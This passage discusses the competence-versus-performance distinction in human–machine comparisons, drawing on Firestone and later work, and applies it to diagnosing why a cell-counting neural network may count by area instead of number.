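The main objection draws on a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, the knowledge or ability a system has, and *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines often neglect this difference. Infants, for example, know something about gravity, since they look longer at an object that seems to float without support, but they still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

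Firestone recommends three ways to compare people and machines more fairly: give machines human limitations, give people the limitations of machines, or adapt the task to each. For example, some networks label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People often choose the same labels when they, too, have to pick from a short list.

Later work applies similar reasoning to language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may fail to answer in the required format and still assign a higher probability to the correct answer. Voudouris (2025) warns in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that tests designed for people can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate an AI system's abilities, and recommends methods from animal research.

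For a network that fails a transfer test, there are at least three alternatives to a missing concept, and experimenters can check each one:

- *Too little training data.* They can train on many more images of the same kind. If the network then transfers better, the amount of data was part of the problem. If it doesn't, the images may still lack the variety it needs.
- *Unfamiliar images.* They can change the colour or background but keep the relation between area and number. If accuracy falls here too, the network may have trouble with any new kind of image.
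- *A poor readout.* They can keep the rest of the network fixed and retrain only its last layer on images where area and number vary independently. If the network then passes tests on further kinds of image, its earlier layers already contained usable information about number.

A network may also measure area only because area gave every answer during training, and it may be able to learn number from other images. Firestone describes a similar case, in which networks classified objects by texture instead of shape. They learned to use shape when researchers trained them on images where texture was useless. Wu and colleagues' network is evidence of a problem that is harder to fix, because it failed on new shapes and sizes even though total area had been useless during training.

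Some failures persist in a fair test, and Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks performed at or near chance. On one such problem, the best network did not improve significantly after a million examples, while people needed six. Firestone concludes that this is a real difference between people and those networks. However, a failure by several networks doesn't show that a whole class of networks lacks the ability. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback connections may not be necessary for a visual reasoning task, contrary to earlier suggestions.

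Success can also be misleading. *Just aware enough* (2026) describes Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries", under appropriate conditions and not by coincidence. A network that uses area can succeed reliably in a laboratory where all the cells are the same size, but only because area happens to match number there.

The laboratory's test conditions should include the drugs it plans to study. If the network miscounts enlarged cells, its counts from experiments with drugs that enlarge cells are unreliable whatever the cause, but the repair depends on the cause. Retraining the last layer may be enough if the network already separates number from area internally. Otherwise, the laboratory needs more varied training images or a different network design.
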